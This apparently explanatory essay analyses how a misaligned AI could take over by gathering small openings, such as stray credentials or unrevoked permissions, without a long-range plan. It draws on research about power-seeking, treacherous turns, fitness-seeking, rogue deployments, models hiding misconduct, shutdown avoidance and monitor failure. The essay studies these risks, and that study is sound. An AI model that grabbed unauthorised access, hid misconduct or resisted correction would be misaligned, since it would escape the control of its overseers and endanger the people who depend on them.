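# Opportunistic AI takeover without a long-range plan

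## The claim and the five steps of its argument

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain power over human affairs that humans can no longer reverse. In the best-known accounts of how this could happen, a system hides its aims and behaves well for years while it gathers strength, then strikes once nobody can stop it. In a less familiar account, a system with short-term aims takes whatever extra access or influence comes within reach, such as a password in a shared file, a permission nobody revoked, or authority that officials hand out faster than usual in an emergency. These gains are not part of a larger scheme, but they add up until humans cannot undo their combined effect.

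A single act can fit either account. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's servers copies an administrator's credentials. An engineer reading the log would see the same event under both accounts. A schemer, the field's word for a system that hides its aims to gain power later, copies the credentials because they will help it control the company in three years, and leaves them alone if copying them might expose it. An opportunist copies them because they make this afternoon's job easier.

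### Misalignment, power and takeover

Both accounts start from a misaligned system, meaning one with aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separates misalignment from incompetence. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock is pursuing the intended aim badly. Misaligned behaviour is competent but serves the wrong aim, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith concedes that there is no rigorous way to tell a fault in a system's objectives from other faults, and relies on the intuitive distinction.

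The same report defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. Money and computing capacity are examples. In the second essay of a 2025 series on the alignment problem, Carlsmith also counts freedom, survival, protection from modification and social influence. Since power is useful for almost anything, systems with very different goals may have reason to seek it, which the field calls instrumental convergence. The concern is power-seeking that nobody asked for. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists resisting shutdown, misrepresenting abilities or motives, escaping from an operating environment and acquiring unauthorised resources, and says that a system has "gone rogue" when it does such things and neither its user nor its designer intended it to.

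*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines takeover, the extreme result, as AI systems "actively seizing power" and thereby disempowering humanity. This excludes cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power for themselves. Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss: people could come under the illegitimate control of AI systems (domination), lose the capacity to build flourishing lives (incapacitation), or lose their influence over the direction of civilisation (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement is closest to what most writers on takeover fear, and it could happen even if everyone were housed and fed.

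*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a strict standard for loss of control in cases where humans survive. They must lose meaningful influence over consequential decisions and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary interruption of control meets that standard.

Carlsmith prefers "loss of control" to "takeover", because "takeover" wrongly suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AI systems with different motives could go rogue separately, keep competing and trading with one another, and still together end up with all the power. The opportunist account has to allow for this possibility.

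### The standard picture

The idea of a patient system comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a society that has watched its driverless cars and military robots become safer as they became smarter. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment, where it behaves well. They let it out, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Its good behaviour in the sandbox was poor evidence of safety, because a hostile system that expected to gain from release would have behaved well too.

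*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the book, divides one version of the takeover into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Third, it prepares in secret. Fourth, it acts in the open, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition. During the secret preparation, the AI works out a "robust long term plan", pretends to be nice and, if it has to, escapes.

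Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly, and one variant comes close to opportunism. An AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do that only by being helpful and charming and by making money, so it does those things without deceit. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal better. If it is already too strong to resist, it acts at once. Otherwise it hides the idea and waits, and only at this point does it begin to conceal anything.

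The dividing line between the branches is a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Other writers thought this threshold was too high to be the only one considered. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala adds the major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe (ten million deaths or more) but not necessarily enough for world domination. Sotala points out that such a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make coordination harder, allowing the next out-of-control system to do more damage.

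Carlsmith's 2021 report presents the worry as an argument with six premises: (1) by 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek unintended power than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in high-impact ways; (5) this power-seeking will, in total, permanently disempower nearly all of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The argument does not require the systems to have long-term objectives. It also does not require a single system with a single plan, because the fifth premise concerns the combined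 effect of all the power-seeking.

The 2025 essay is more exacting about the individual system. In its central case, an AI goes rogue only if it meets conditions of three sorts:

- Planning: the system can search over plans and choose between them, and its behaviour in the case at hand really does come from such a search. It sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out. The plans it considers include rogue ones, which takes enough knowledge of the world to see what power would bring.
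- Motivation: it cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and the outcome lies far enough ahead to leave time for getting the power and using it. (A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to profit from hacking into more computers.)
- Incentives: all things considered, its best rogue option looks better to it than its best option of behaving.

Carlsmith thinks writers have neglected the incentives, and explains them with an employee who is wondering whether to hack her company's payment system. She gives herself even odds. Success means about $10 million and a life on the run, failure may mean arrest, and the alternative is to carry on with her job. Carlsmith gives no formula, but a rough one captures the comparison. Let *p* be the chance of success, *A* the value of the prize (her ambition), *I* her reluctance to do what the theft requires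 (her inhibition), *F* how much she dreads failing, and *S* her satisfaction with the job she has. She steals if

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

A decisive strategic advantage makes this very simple. When success is nearly certain, *p* is close to 1 and the dread of failure drops out. When there are many routes to success, the system can choose one it has little reluctance to take, so *I* shrinks too. The condition then reduces to *A* > *S*, which means the system only has to prefer ruling to not ruling, by however little. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worry relied heavily on this simplification, and that without it the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will go for it" needs much more argument.

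### The opportunist argument

In the opportunist account, an agent repeatedly weighs a small gain against the risk of pursuing it. For example, an agent deciding whether to use a stray credential considers that it could finish a job slightly faster but might lose a permission. It never has to decide whether ruling the world would be worth the risk. The argument that such choices could end in takeover has five steps.

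1. More access or resources would serve the system's aims now. An agent with an hour to complete a task may complete it sooner, or more reliably, with extra computing capacity or wider permissions.
2. Openings appear, and the system notices and uses them. An opening is a period in which a gain in power is unusually cheap, such as a crisis, a security lapse or an unused permission. The system does not have to create the opening or see it coming.
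3. Gains last and make later gains easier. A credential copied on Monday may still work on Friday, and may unlock a machine that holds three more.
4. The total can pass the point where humans can reverse it. No single gain has to be large, and nobody, the system included, has to notice when the total crosses the line.
5. The system can hold the position without planning ahead. It deals with each threat to its access as the threat arrives, in the same way that it got the access.

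The argument needs all five steps, so a critic has to refute only one. Critics may reject step 1 because they think a short-sighted system has no use for power, or step 2 because they trust security and monitoring or think early grabs for power would expose the system. They may reject step 3 because they expect people to revoke the system's access, patch the flaws it used and take back what it gained. They may reject step 4 because they think scattered gains will stay small compared with the resources of states and companies, or step 5 because they think keeping power takes sustained foresight.

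Even people who worry mainly about schemers have granted part of this. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes AIs that play along during training in order to gain power later from "behavioural schemers", which eventually take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter describes an AI that protects itself for fairly short-sighted reasons and ends up with lasting power. Such an AI would not set up something that would secure its power in ten years but give it none before then. The reply accepts that seeking short-term power for short-term goals "can lead to long-term power as a side effect", and that an AI could get there without being a behavioural schemer. The reply concedes only that this is possible, and leaves open how often such side effects would be large.

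The opportunist argument still relies on several of Carlsmith's conditions. The system must care about outcomes, understand its surroundings well enough to recognise an opening, and judge the gain worth taking. It doesn't need a plan that stays coherent over months, or any concern for what happens after the current task. But if the takeover depends on many separate systems, proponents must also explain why enough of them would go rogue within the same period, before humans have caught and corrected the early cases. Carlsmith raises this problem for uncoordinated power-seeking in general.

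### Power taken and power handed over

An argument about small gains adding up can sound like gradual disempowerment, a different idea. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so an economy that ignored its workers and customers would stop functioning. That dependence fades as AI takes over the work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to win over governments and public opinion, while the people who might have resisted lose bargaining power.

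In this process no AI system has to seize anything. Kulveit and colleagues say that it could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and their account does not rely on uncoordinated grabs either. Firms and governments hand over functions because those that refuse lose out to those that don't. The paper therefore says that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the outcome. It would be enough to prevent the takeover described in the opportunist argument, because that argument assumes a misaligned system, and a system whose aims its developers endorse is not misaligned.

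| | Planned takeover | Opportunistic takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI systems come to hold power | Secret preparation, then a strike | Separate gains, taken as openings appear | People and institutions hand it over |
| Needs misaligned systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs a long-range plan | Yes | No | No |

Pace alone does not separate these cases. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts gradual scenarios with accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control, but an opportunistic takeover could consist of seizures and still be as slow as any gradual scenario. Writers also use "takeover" differently. In Sotala's "gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals voluntarily turn functions over to AI until they depend on it, which is not yet a takeover by Bales's definition.

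The two processes can also reinforce each other. Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power as losses of control, but notes that they make rogue behaviour more effective. For example, an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work is well placed to sabotage that security. Carlsmith describes a spectrum. At one end, a system confined to a secure laboratory escapes and takes over although people had granted it almost no power. At the other, AI systems run the companies, courts and armies before any AI system goes rogue. An opportunist could start anywhere on this spectrum, and would have to seize less power if people had already handed over more.

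## What it means to act without a long-range plan

An agent can be "short-horizon" in at least four ways, and a claim that holds for one of them may fail for another.

- Little lookahead: the agent searches only a few steps into the future before it acts.
- A short horizon of concern: the outcomes it cares about lie close to the present.
- A short span of coherent execution: it may choose a long course of action, but it soon drifts off it.
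- No settled intention about the future: it has not decided what it will do later, even if it has thought about it.

Everyday examples show the difference between looking far ahead, caring about the distant future, and carrying out a plan. A car's navigation program searches a huge number of road combinations, but nothing that happens after arrival affects its choice, so it combines deep lookahead with a short horizon of concern. A worker who puts a tenth of every pay packet into a pension out of habit has the reverse combination, because she cares about how she will live at seventy but does no searching on payday. Carlsmith mentions a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. That person had a plan, perhaps with a purpose decades away, but didn't carry it out.

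A simple chess program has every part of a long-range plan except settled intentions. On each turn it searches many moves ahead, plays the first move of the best line it finds and discards the rest. Its next move is still open until it searches again, though an observer would see steady progress towards checkmate.

A long-range plan is a sequence of steps chosen in advance because it is expected to lead to a distant outcome. The chess program plans in this sense because it chooses a sequence and plays the first move for the sake of the last, even though it may change the sequence every turn. A misaligned system that recalculated its route to power every morning would also be a planner. An opportunist may be able to plan, but no such route, settled or provisional, explains its current actions. Carlsmith points out that a language model asked for a business plan may write a decent one without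 choosing its words by predicting their consequences.

### What a plan adds to a desire

The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention helps explain what the opportunist lacks. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that intentions differ from desires because forming an intention means settling in advance on what to do. Someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but cannot rationally intend to do both. People form intentions largely to coordinate their activities over time and with each other, which works only if they could carry out all those intentions together.

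Bratman later worked with two computer scientists on a design for an artificial agent built around this idea. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time and the world changes meanwhile. Plans reduce how much an agent has to think. An agent who has decided to read a certain book today can concentrate on whether to borrow it or buy it, and can ignore options that would stop her reading it. The plan has to be fairly stable for this to work, but it can leave out details. She can decide to buy the book and choose the route to the shop and the credit card later.

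An opportunist has no plan for the distant future, so no intention about next year rules out anything it might do today. If an administrator revokes a permission that a planner needed for a later step, the planner has to find a substitute, while an opportunist carries on with whatever access it still has. An opportunist also has little reason to take a step that is useful only if it takes a particular second step six months later, because it has not decided to take that second step.

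Bratman calls the ability to settle on plans "a kind of universal means" because it helps with very different goals. This complicates the opportunist argument, because if planning, like power, is useful for almost anything, a capable system with a distant aim may well start to plan. But one of the reasons for planning ahead may be weaker for machines than for people. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that an agent with effectively unlimited computing capacity for its task could deliberate from scratch each time, without needing earlier plans to narrow its options. Cariani thinks many ordinary problems, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation, are too open-ended for that. An agent may also need settled plans to coordinate with others, however fast it thinks.

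### Planners take opportunities too

Psychologists have used "opportunistic" for something milder than acting without a plan. In *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, a RAND Corporation report for the US Office of Naval Research, Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978) defined planning as "the predetermination of a course of action aimed at achieving a goal." They collected thirty transcripts from five people who planned a day's errands aloud in several versions of the task.

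In the transcript that the report analyses in detail, a college graduate with a map of an imaginary town has to get from a health club at 11:00 to a parking garage by 5:30, with more errands than he can expect to finish. He sorts them into essential and optional, then starts looking for the nearest one. While looking, he notices a group of errands in the southeast and decides to head that way. Later he plans a short cut that happens to pass a newsstand, and adds a gardening magazine he had classed as optional, since it will "only take a second". He adds a toy for the dog in much the same way.

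Here the details kept changing the outline, whereas on the older view planners settle an abstract outline first and then fill in the details. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth admit that their model is largely speculative, and they cite another study in which people planning dinner menus worked from the outline down. They suggest that this suits familiar, constrained problems, and that a more opportunistic approach suits complex and uncertain ones. A takeover would surely be complex and uncertain, so even a schemer would probably plan it opportunistically.

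Planners also change course while carrying out a plan. The design by Bratman and colleagues includes one component that generates new options when the surroundings change, and another that allows some of them to be considered even though they conflict with the plan. Cariani gives the example of someone who has booked train tickets and a hotel to see a Broadway musical, but may have reason to reconsider when a favourite artist announces a show in the Washington area.

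An unplanned gain, such as a copied password, is poor evidence that an agent has no plan. The opportunities it passes up may be more informative, because an agent with a plan may refuse a gain that is well worth the immediate risk in order to protect a later step. A single refusal would prove little, since the agent might have judged the risk too high, but a pattern of refusing useful, low-risk gains would be hard to explain as opportunism.

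### Three hard cases

A burglar who tries every door on a street and enters the first that opens has a short-range plan but no distant aim. His plan is partial, because he has decided to steal something but not which house to steal it from. Bratman describes a similar case, in which a player tries to hit the targets in two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. It makes sense for the player to try for both, since that raises his chance of hitting one, but not to intend to hit both. The burglar likewise tries each door without intending to enter that house in particular.

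The case is harder to classify if he does this every night because he is saving for a boat. He now has a distant aim and repeats an action that he expects to get him there. This is closer to a policy than a long-range plan, because it fixes how he responds to a kind of situation without specifying particular steps or their order, though a critic could call it a very thin plan. If number 12 is locked, he tries number 14, and nothing later depends on number 12. An AI system that took every easily obtained permission because permissions tend to be useful would be in the same position. Both count as opportunists here, but they are close to the boundary.

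A careerist who has wanted to lead her country since she was fifteen, but has no idea how to get there, has a distant aim without a plan. If she intended to become prime minister, she would be under pressure to work out the means, but a mere ambition creates no such pressure and can coexist with wishes that conflict with it. In Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*, Bratman gives the example of wishing to be a millionaire while also wishing not to spend much time earning money.

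A careerist's ambition can still shape what she does. She may take one job over another because it looks more promising, without knowing where it leads. *Opportunistic Memory* (Hammond, 1989) describes a similar mechanism in computer programs that scheduled truck routes and planned errands. A program stored any goal it could not pursue and revived it when its surroundings offered a chance. These programs partly worked out in advance which chances might arise, so they were not pure opportunists. *Noticing Opportunities in a Rich Environment* (Brand and Birnbaum, 1990) describes recognising a chance when it comes as a talent that opportunistic planning requires. Cosimo de' Medici, who came to dominate fifteenth-century Florence, may have been a careerist of this kind.

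The last case is an AI system whose only goal is to finish today's task, such as moving a company's database to new servers by midnight. It may make a detailed plan with hundreds of steps and look far ahead through them before it starts. But its goal doesn't extend past today, so it has neither a long-range plan nor a distant aim.

That conclusion depends on how much a system can do in a day because, as Carlsmith notes, a faster system needs less time to gain and use power. If a system could seize control of a whole industry's computers within hours and benefit from them the same day, a plan covering only that day could be a takeover plan. "Distant" therefore has to mean far enough away to leave time for gaining and using power on a large scale, which may take anywhere from hours to years, depending on the system.

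### Why looking one step ahead can be enough

Little lookahead is the easiest of the four properties to mistake for short-sightedness. An agent that considers only its next action can behave as if it had planned the whole future, if it has good enough scores for the positions that action could lead to. This result comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who showed how to break a long decision problem into single steps.

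Let *v*(*s*) be the true long-run value of being in state *s*, meaning the total reward an agent can collect from there if it always chooses well. When each action has a certain result, Bellman's equation is

*v*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [*r* + *γv*(*s′*)],

where *r* is the immediate reward for the action, *s′* is the state it leads to, and *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts against the same reward now. In the example below *γ* is 1, so later rewards count in full.

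Suppose an agent can have low, medium or high access to a computer system. At any level it can finish its job and stop, and higher access lets it do the job better. From low or medium access, it can instead use a step to move up a level. Moving from medium to high lowers its score by one point, perhaps because it takes time.

| Access now | Action | Immediate reward | Value of next state | Total |
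|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Finish | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Low | Gain access | 0 | 9 | **9** |
| Medium | Finish | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | Gain access | −1 | 10 | **9** |
| High | Finish | 10 | 0 | **10** |

The values come from working backwards. High access is worth 10, the reward for finishing, which is the agent's only option there. Medium access is worth 9, because losing 1 to reach a state worth 10 is better than finishing for 3. Low access is also worth 9, because gaining access gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 9.

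An agent that looks only at immediate rewards finishes at once and gets 2. An agent that looks one step ahead and adds the true value of the next state gains access twice, then finishes, for a total of 0 − 1 + 10 = 9, the highest possible. When this second agent makes its first choice, it doesn't consider high access, only that medium access has a value of 9, which already includes the later rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, adds that if the agent stores values for actions instead of states, it does not need to look ahead even one step.

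Calculating exact scores, however, requires accurate knowledge of how the environment works, enough computing power, and a description of each state that includes everything relevant to what happens next. Even for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, the calculation would have taken thousands of years on the fastest computers of the textbook's day, according to the textbook. In practice, systems use approximate scores, which they can learn from experience. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program played exceptionally well this way, although it may have made very bad decisions in positions that never come up against expert players.

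The same can happen in the three-state example. Suppose the agent has never had high access and scores it at 0. With medium access, it scores finishing at 3 and gaining more access at −1, so it finishes. It still moves from low to medium access, because 3 is more than 2, but it ends with 3 points when it could have had 9.

Tesauro's program practised backgammon thousands of times, but no AI system has practised taking over the world in this way. A system's scores for the stages of a takeover would have to carry over from other experience, perhaps of computer networks, negotiations or business, and nobody knows how well they would. A developer who finds that a system searches only a few steps ahead therefore cannot conclude that it will act short-sightedly. But anyone who defends the opportunist argument by appealing to excellent scores is still assuming that the system has foresight, and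 has to explain how the system learned it.

### A weak and a strong version

These distinctions give two versions of the claim that a misaligned system could take over without a long-range plan. In the weak version, the system has a distant aim but no plan for reaching it, like the careerist. In the strong version, it has neither, like the system whose only aim is to finish today's task.

The weak version requires fewer assumptions. A system that cares about the distant future has an obvious reason to gather power and keep it. It could come to care without its developers intending it to. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that a system might learn an idea of harmlessness that includes minimising harm even in the distant future. It is harder to explain why a system with this aim that is capable enough to take over would not plan. Perhaps events are too unpredictable for a long plan to be worth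 much, or perhaps learned scores serve the same purpose as a plan.

The strong version would apply to more systems, and it would be more worrying if true, because developers could not prevent this kind of takeover just by making sure that their systems have no long-term aims. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs with unbounded time horizons, although some useful tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, need fairly long ones. Many other useful tasks are short, and Carlsmith thinks these are unlikely to give even a very competent system an incentive to acquire power on a large scale. Anyone who defends the strong version therefore has to explain why a system with no interest in the future would acquire lasting power.

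## Why a system with short aims would take power

Step 1 of the opportunist argument, that more access or resources would serve a system's aims now, holds only if the system has time to gain the power and use it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has to get someone coffee within five minutes. If it cannot take over the world in that time, doing so will not help it get the coffee. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophical critique of instrumental convergence, describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

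Neither example rules out taking power that arrives soon enough to be useful. If the robot fetching the coffee finds an unlocked staff door that would save it a minute, it has a reason to go through, even though it cares about nothing beyond those five minutes.

### How long a wait is worth

A small model makes the condition exact. Suppose an agent has two options. With option A, it carries on with the access it has and earns 1 point per step forever. With option B, it spends *k* steps gaining power, earns nothing in that time, and then earns *R* points per step forever. If *γ* is its discount factor, the options are worth

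A: 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*)

B: *γ*^*k* × *R*/(1 − *γ*).

Option B is better when *γ*^*k* × *R* is greater than 1. For any wait of at least one step, that means

*γ* > *R*^(−1/*k*).

| Steps before the power pays (*k*) | Discount factor needed if *R* = 10 | Discount factor needed if *R* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

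With no wait, option B is better whenever *R* is more than 1, even for an agent that counts only the present step. In this model, an opening is an event that lowers *k*. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would need 100 steps of work to get administrator access that would make it ten times as productive. It will never do that work, but if somebody leaves the administrator's password in a shared file, it will use the password.

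The time an agent will wait for a gain grows much more slowly than the size of the gain. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will wait up to 21 steps to become ten times as productive, and only up to 43 steps to become a hundred times as productive. A short-sighted agent could therefore ignore even the largest gain if it is distant, and still keep taking small ones that are close.

The coffee has a deadline, which is a different kind of limit. Suppose the agent has *T* steps left, values them all equally and cares about nothing afterwards. Option A is then worth *T* and option B is worth *R*(*T* − *k*), so B is better when *T* is greater than *kR*/(*R* − 1). If a tenfold gain takes 10 steps to get, B is better when at least 12 steps remain. If the gain takes 100 steps, at least 112 must remain. If the gain is immediate, B is better under any deadline.

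Risk affects whether an attempt is worthwhile even when the reward is immediate. If the attempt has a chance *q* of failing and leaving the agent with nothing, the agent should try only if (1 − *q*)*R* is more than 1. It would accept almost a 90% chance of failure to get ten times as much (*R* = 10), but only about 9% to get a tenth more (*R* = 1.1). Attempts for small gains should therefore be easy to deter, provided that the penalty comes within the period the agent cares about.

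The model also depends on the assumption that power would raise the agent's score, but often it would not. A system translating a letter has little use for a hundred more servers, and someone who doubts step 1 can reasonably argue that much ordinary work is like this. Step 1 is more plausible for tasks limited by computing capacity, permissions or time.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

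Some researchers have tried to show more generally that most goals favour seeking power, whatever the task. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how much reward an ideal agent could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A state from which an agent can reach many others has high power because the agent can probably reach states with high rewards, whichever reward function it has.

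Turner and colleagues proved theorems about what is best for "most" reward functions. Shuffling which states get which rewards produces different versions of a reward function. The agent "tends" to turn right if, for every reward function, at least as many of these versions favour turning right as favour turning left. This happens at every discount factor if turning right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have on the left, and the two directions lead to separate places. If the right also offers useful extra options, the tendency is strict for discount factors between 0 and 1. At 0, the agent goes to whichever next state has the higher reward, and neither direction has an advantage if the rewards are random and independent.

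Another small example shows how the tendency fades. An agent can turn left, into a corridor that leads to one room where it must stay forever, or right, into a corridor that leads to a choice of two such rooms. Each corridor and each room has a random reward between 0 and 1. Turning right is better 67% of the time with a discount factor of 0.9, 62% with 0.5, 52% with 0.1 and 50% with 0. The advantage shrinks because the extra room can only improve rewards that come after the corridor, and the agent values those less as the discount factor falls.

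The results about shutdown apply to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Such agents tend to avoid states they can never leave, because staying active keeps more outcomes available. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leaves the player on a single "game over" screen, while surviving keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only for discount factors close to 1. An agent with such a discount factor is almost the opposite of the system in the strong version of the opportunist claim.

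A low discount factor does not guarantee harmless behaviour, however. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if a reward function makes some behaviour optimal at one discount factor between 0 and 1, then for any other discount factor in that range there is a reward function that makes exactly the same behaviour optimal. The new function compensates for the change in discounting by including the value of later steps in the immediate reward. If a developer rewarded an agent for each step towards wider access, the agent would seek access even if it cared very little about the future.

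Critics argue that the theorems establish little about takeover, even for far-sighted agents. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that although money would help him achieve many of his goals, he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorems show only that agents tend to keep their options open. To support the usual argument for catastrophe, they would have to show that agents want enough power to disempower humanity permanently and are willing to do what is needed to get it.

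Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions at all, because designers choose them rather than drawing them at random. To show how odd the counting can be, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it might do nothing but count sheep. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would treat all that sheep-counting as equivalent to being off, but then they can no longer infer much from shutdown being only one state. If they instead accept that most agents would tend to go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

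Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random, and reaches a more mixed verdict. In a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Over a series of choices, it is more likely to pick options that allow more choices later. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but none towards acquiring resources as such. The bias towards further choices can work against survival. If an agent could either take a safe option that left it no further choices or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lived, the bias would favour Russian roulette.

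The more recent paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges one of the biases that Gallow accepts. It argues that rationality alone does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. This weakens one classic reason for expecting an AI to resist modification, but the opportunist argument does not depend on that reason.

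Thorstad's objection that an agent may want some power without wanting enough to disempower everyone has less force against the opportunist argument, because an opportunist need only want the next small gain. That leaves the later steps of the argument to establish how these gains add up. His point about scruples still applies, since an agent that cares about permission may leave a stray password alone even if it would be very useful.

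Gallow's argument about costs helps explain why openings matter. He says being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. An opening reduces that cost. But Gallow also warns that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say a gain would cost an AI little without assuming something about its desires. The best support for step 1 therefore comes from the aims AI systems are likely to have, rather than from a count of all the aims they could have.

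### Systems that mainly want to score well

One likely set of aims comes from training. Developers train AI systems by scoring their work, and current systems sometimes pursue the score in ways nobody intended, such as writing code that works only for the test cases. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a family of misaligned systems with this motivation, called fitness-seekers. Some want a high reward for the current episode, the stretch of activity over which training scores them. Others want training to reinforce each of their actions, and others want developers to deploy them. These simple goals would do well across many kinds of training, so training could easily produce them.

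Fitness-seekers are less ambitious than schemers because their wishes are usually easy to grant. A developer can easily give a high score to a system that wants one, and humans can stay in charge. A schemer that wants control over the world's resources can get it only by taking it from everyone else.

Copies of a reward-seeking system also have less reason to cooperate than copies of a schemer. A schemer's copies may all aim for the same future, so one can make a sacrifice for another. A reward-seeking copy seeks reward for its own episode, and Redwood Research observes that it would report another copy's misconduct if that earned it a better score. Using one copy to monitor another is therefore more promising. The monitor can still fail, for example if a harmful action looks harmless enough that approving it seems likely to score better.

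The size of the episode matters for the same reason as the deadline in the model. If an episode contains only a few actions, a system has little chance of taking over before it ends, and gains nothing from a takeover that succeeds afterwards. An episode that lasts for months and covers a whole research programme gives the system much more opportunity. The system's incentive depends on how large it believes the episode to be, which may differ from what the developer intended.

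Some fitness-seekers fit this description poorly. A system that wants to keep doing the work throughout deployment may hide its own misconduct, or even another copy's, because developers might withdraw it if they found out. Redwood Research considers this kind of fitness-seeker the closest to a schemer, and it would take more to satisfy.

Even a system with a modest goal might use force if force were the most reliable way to get what it wants. Redwood Research calls this outcome enforcement. Suppose a system wants a high score and would get it with probability *c* by cooperating and with probability *p* by force. If it has no objection to using force and would lose only the score if it failed, force is the better choice when *p* is greater than *c*. If developers grant the score 99% of the time when the system cooperates, it would have to be more than 99% sure that force would succeed. A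 schemer might accept much worse odds, because cooperation gives it so little of what it wants.

This comparison explains why the same system could be safe while it is weak and dangerous once it is strong. It also explains one proposed remedy. If developers reliably give fitness-seekers most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate, *c* rises and force becomes less attractive. A crisis could have the opposite effect, since it might both make people less predictable and weaken their defences. Redwood Research imagines a superhuman system that does not trust humans to keep granting its wishes during a chaotic shift in the balance of power. Redwood Research also expects that selfish copies would find a way to pool their efforts if they had to do so to take over.

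Redwood Research shares some of the scepticism about whether a wish for reward within one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the whole world, and suspects that systems capable of doing so would by then have acquired more ambitious aims. Smaller seizures of power need less of a motive. A fitness-seeker might start a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run on a developer's computers without authorisation or oversight, merely to look around unmonitored, and it would then have the deployment to hide.

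A system whose wishes take few resources to satisfy is also easy to recruit. A more ambitious AI, or a person seeking power, could promise a fitness-seeker a high reward for its help, and the promise would be credible because it would be so easy to keep. The fitness-seeker would then use an opportunity to take power on behalf of someone else, who might well have a long-range plan. This would still be dangerous, but it would no longer be a takeover without a plan.

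### Whether shorter horizons remove the incentive

If long horizons give systems a reason to seek power, an obvious response is not to build systems that have them. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their clearest example is an AI that plans far ahead to maximise its reward. If humans may at some point withhold the reward, the AI has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it has the opportunity. They argue that testing is unlikely to reveal this incentive in a capable enough agent, so they want controls on building such agents as well as on using them.

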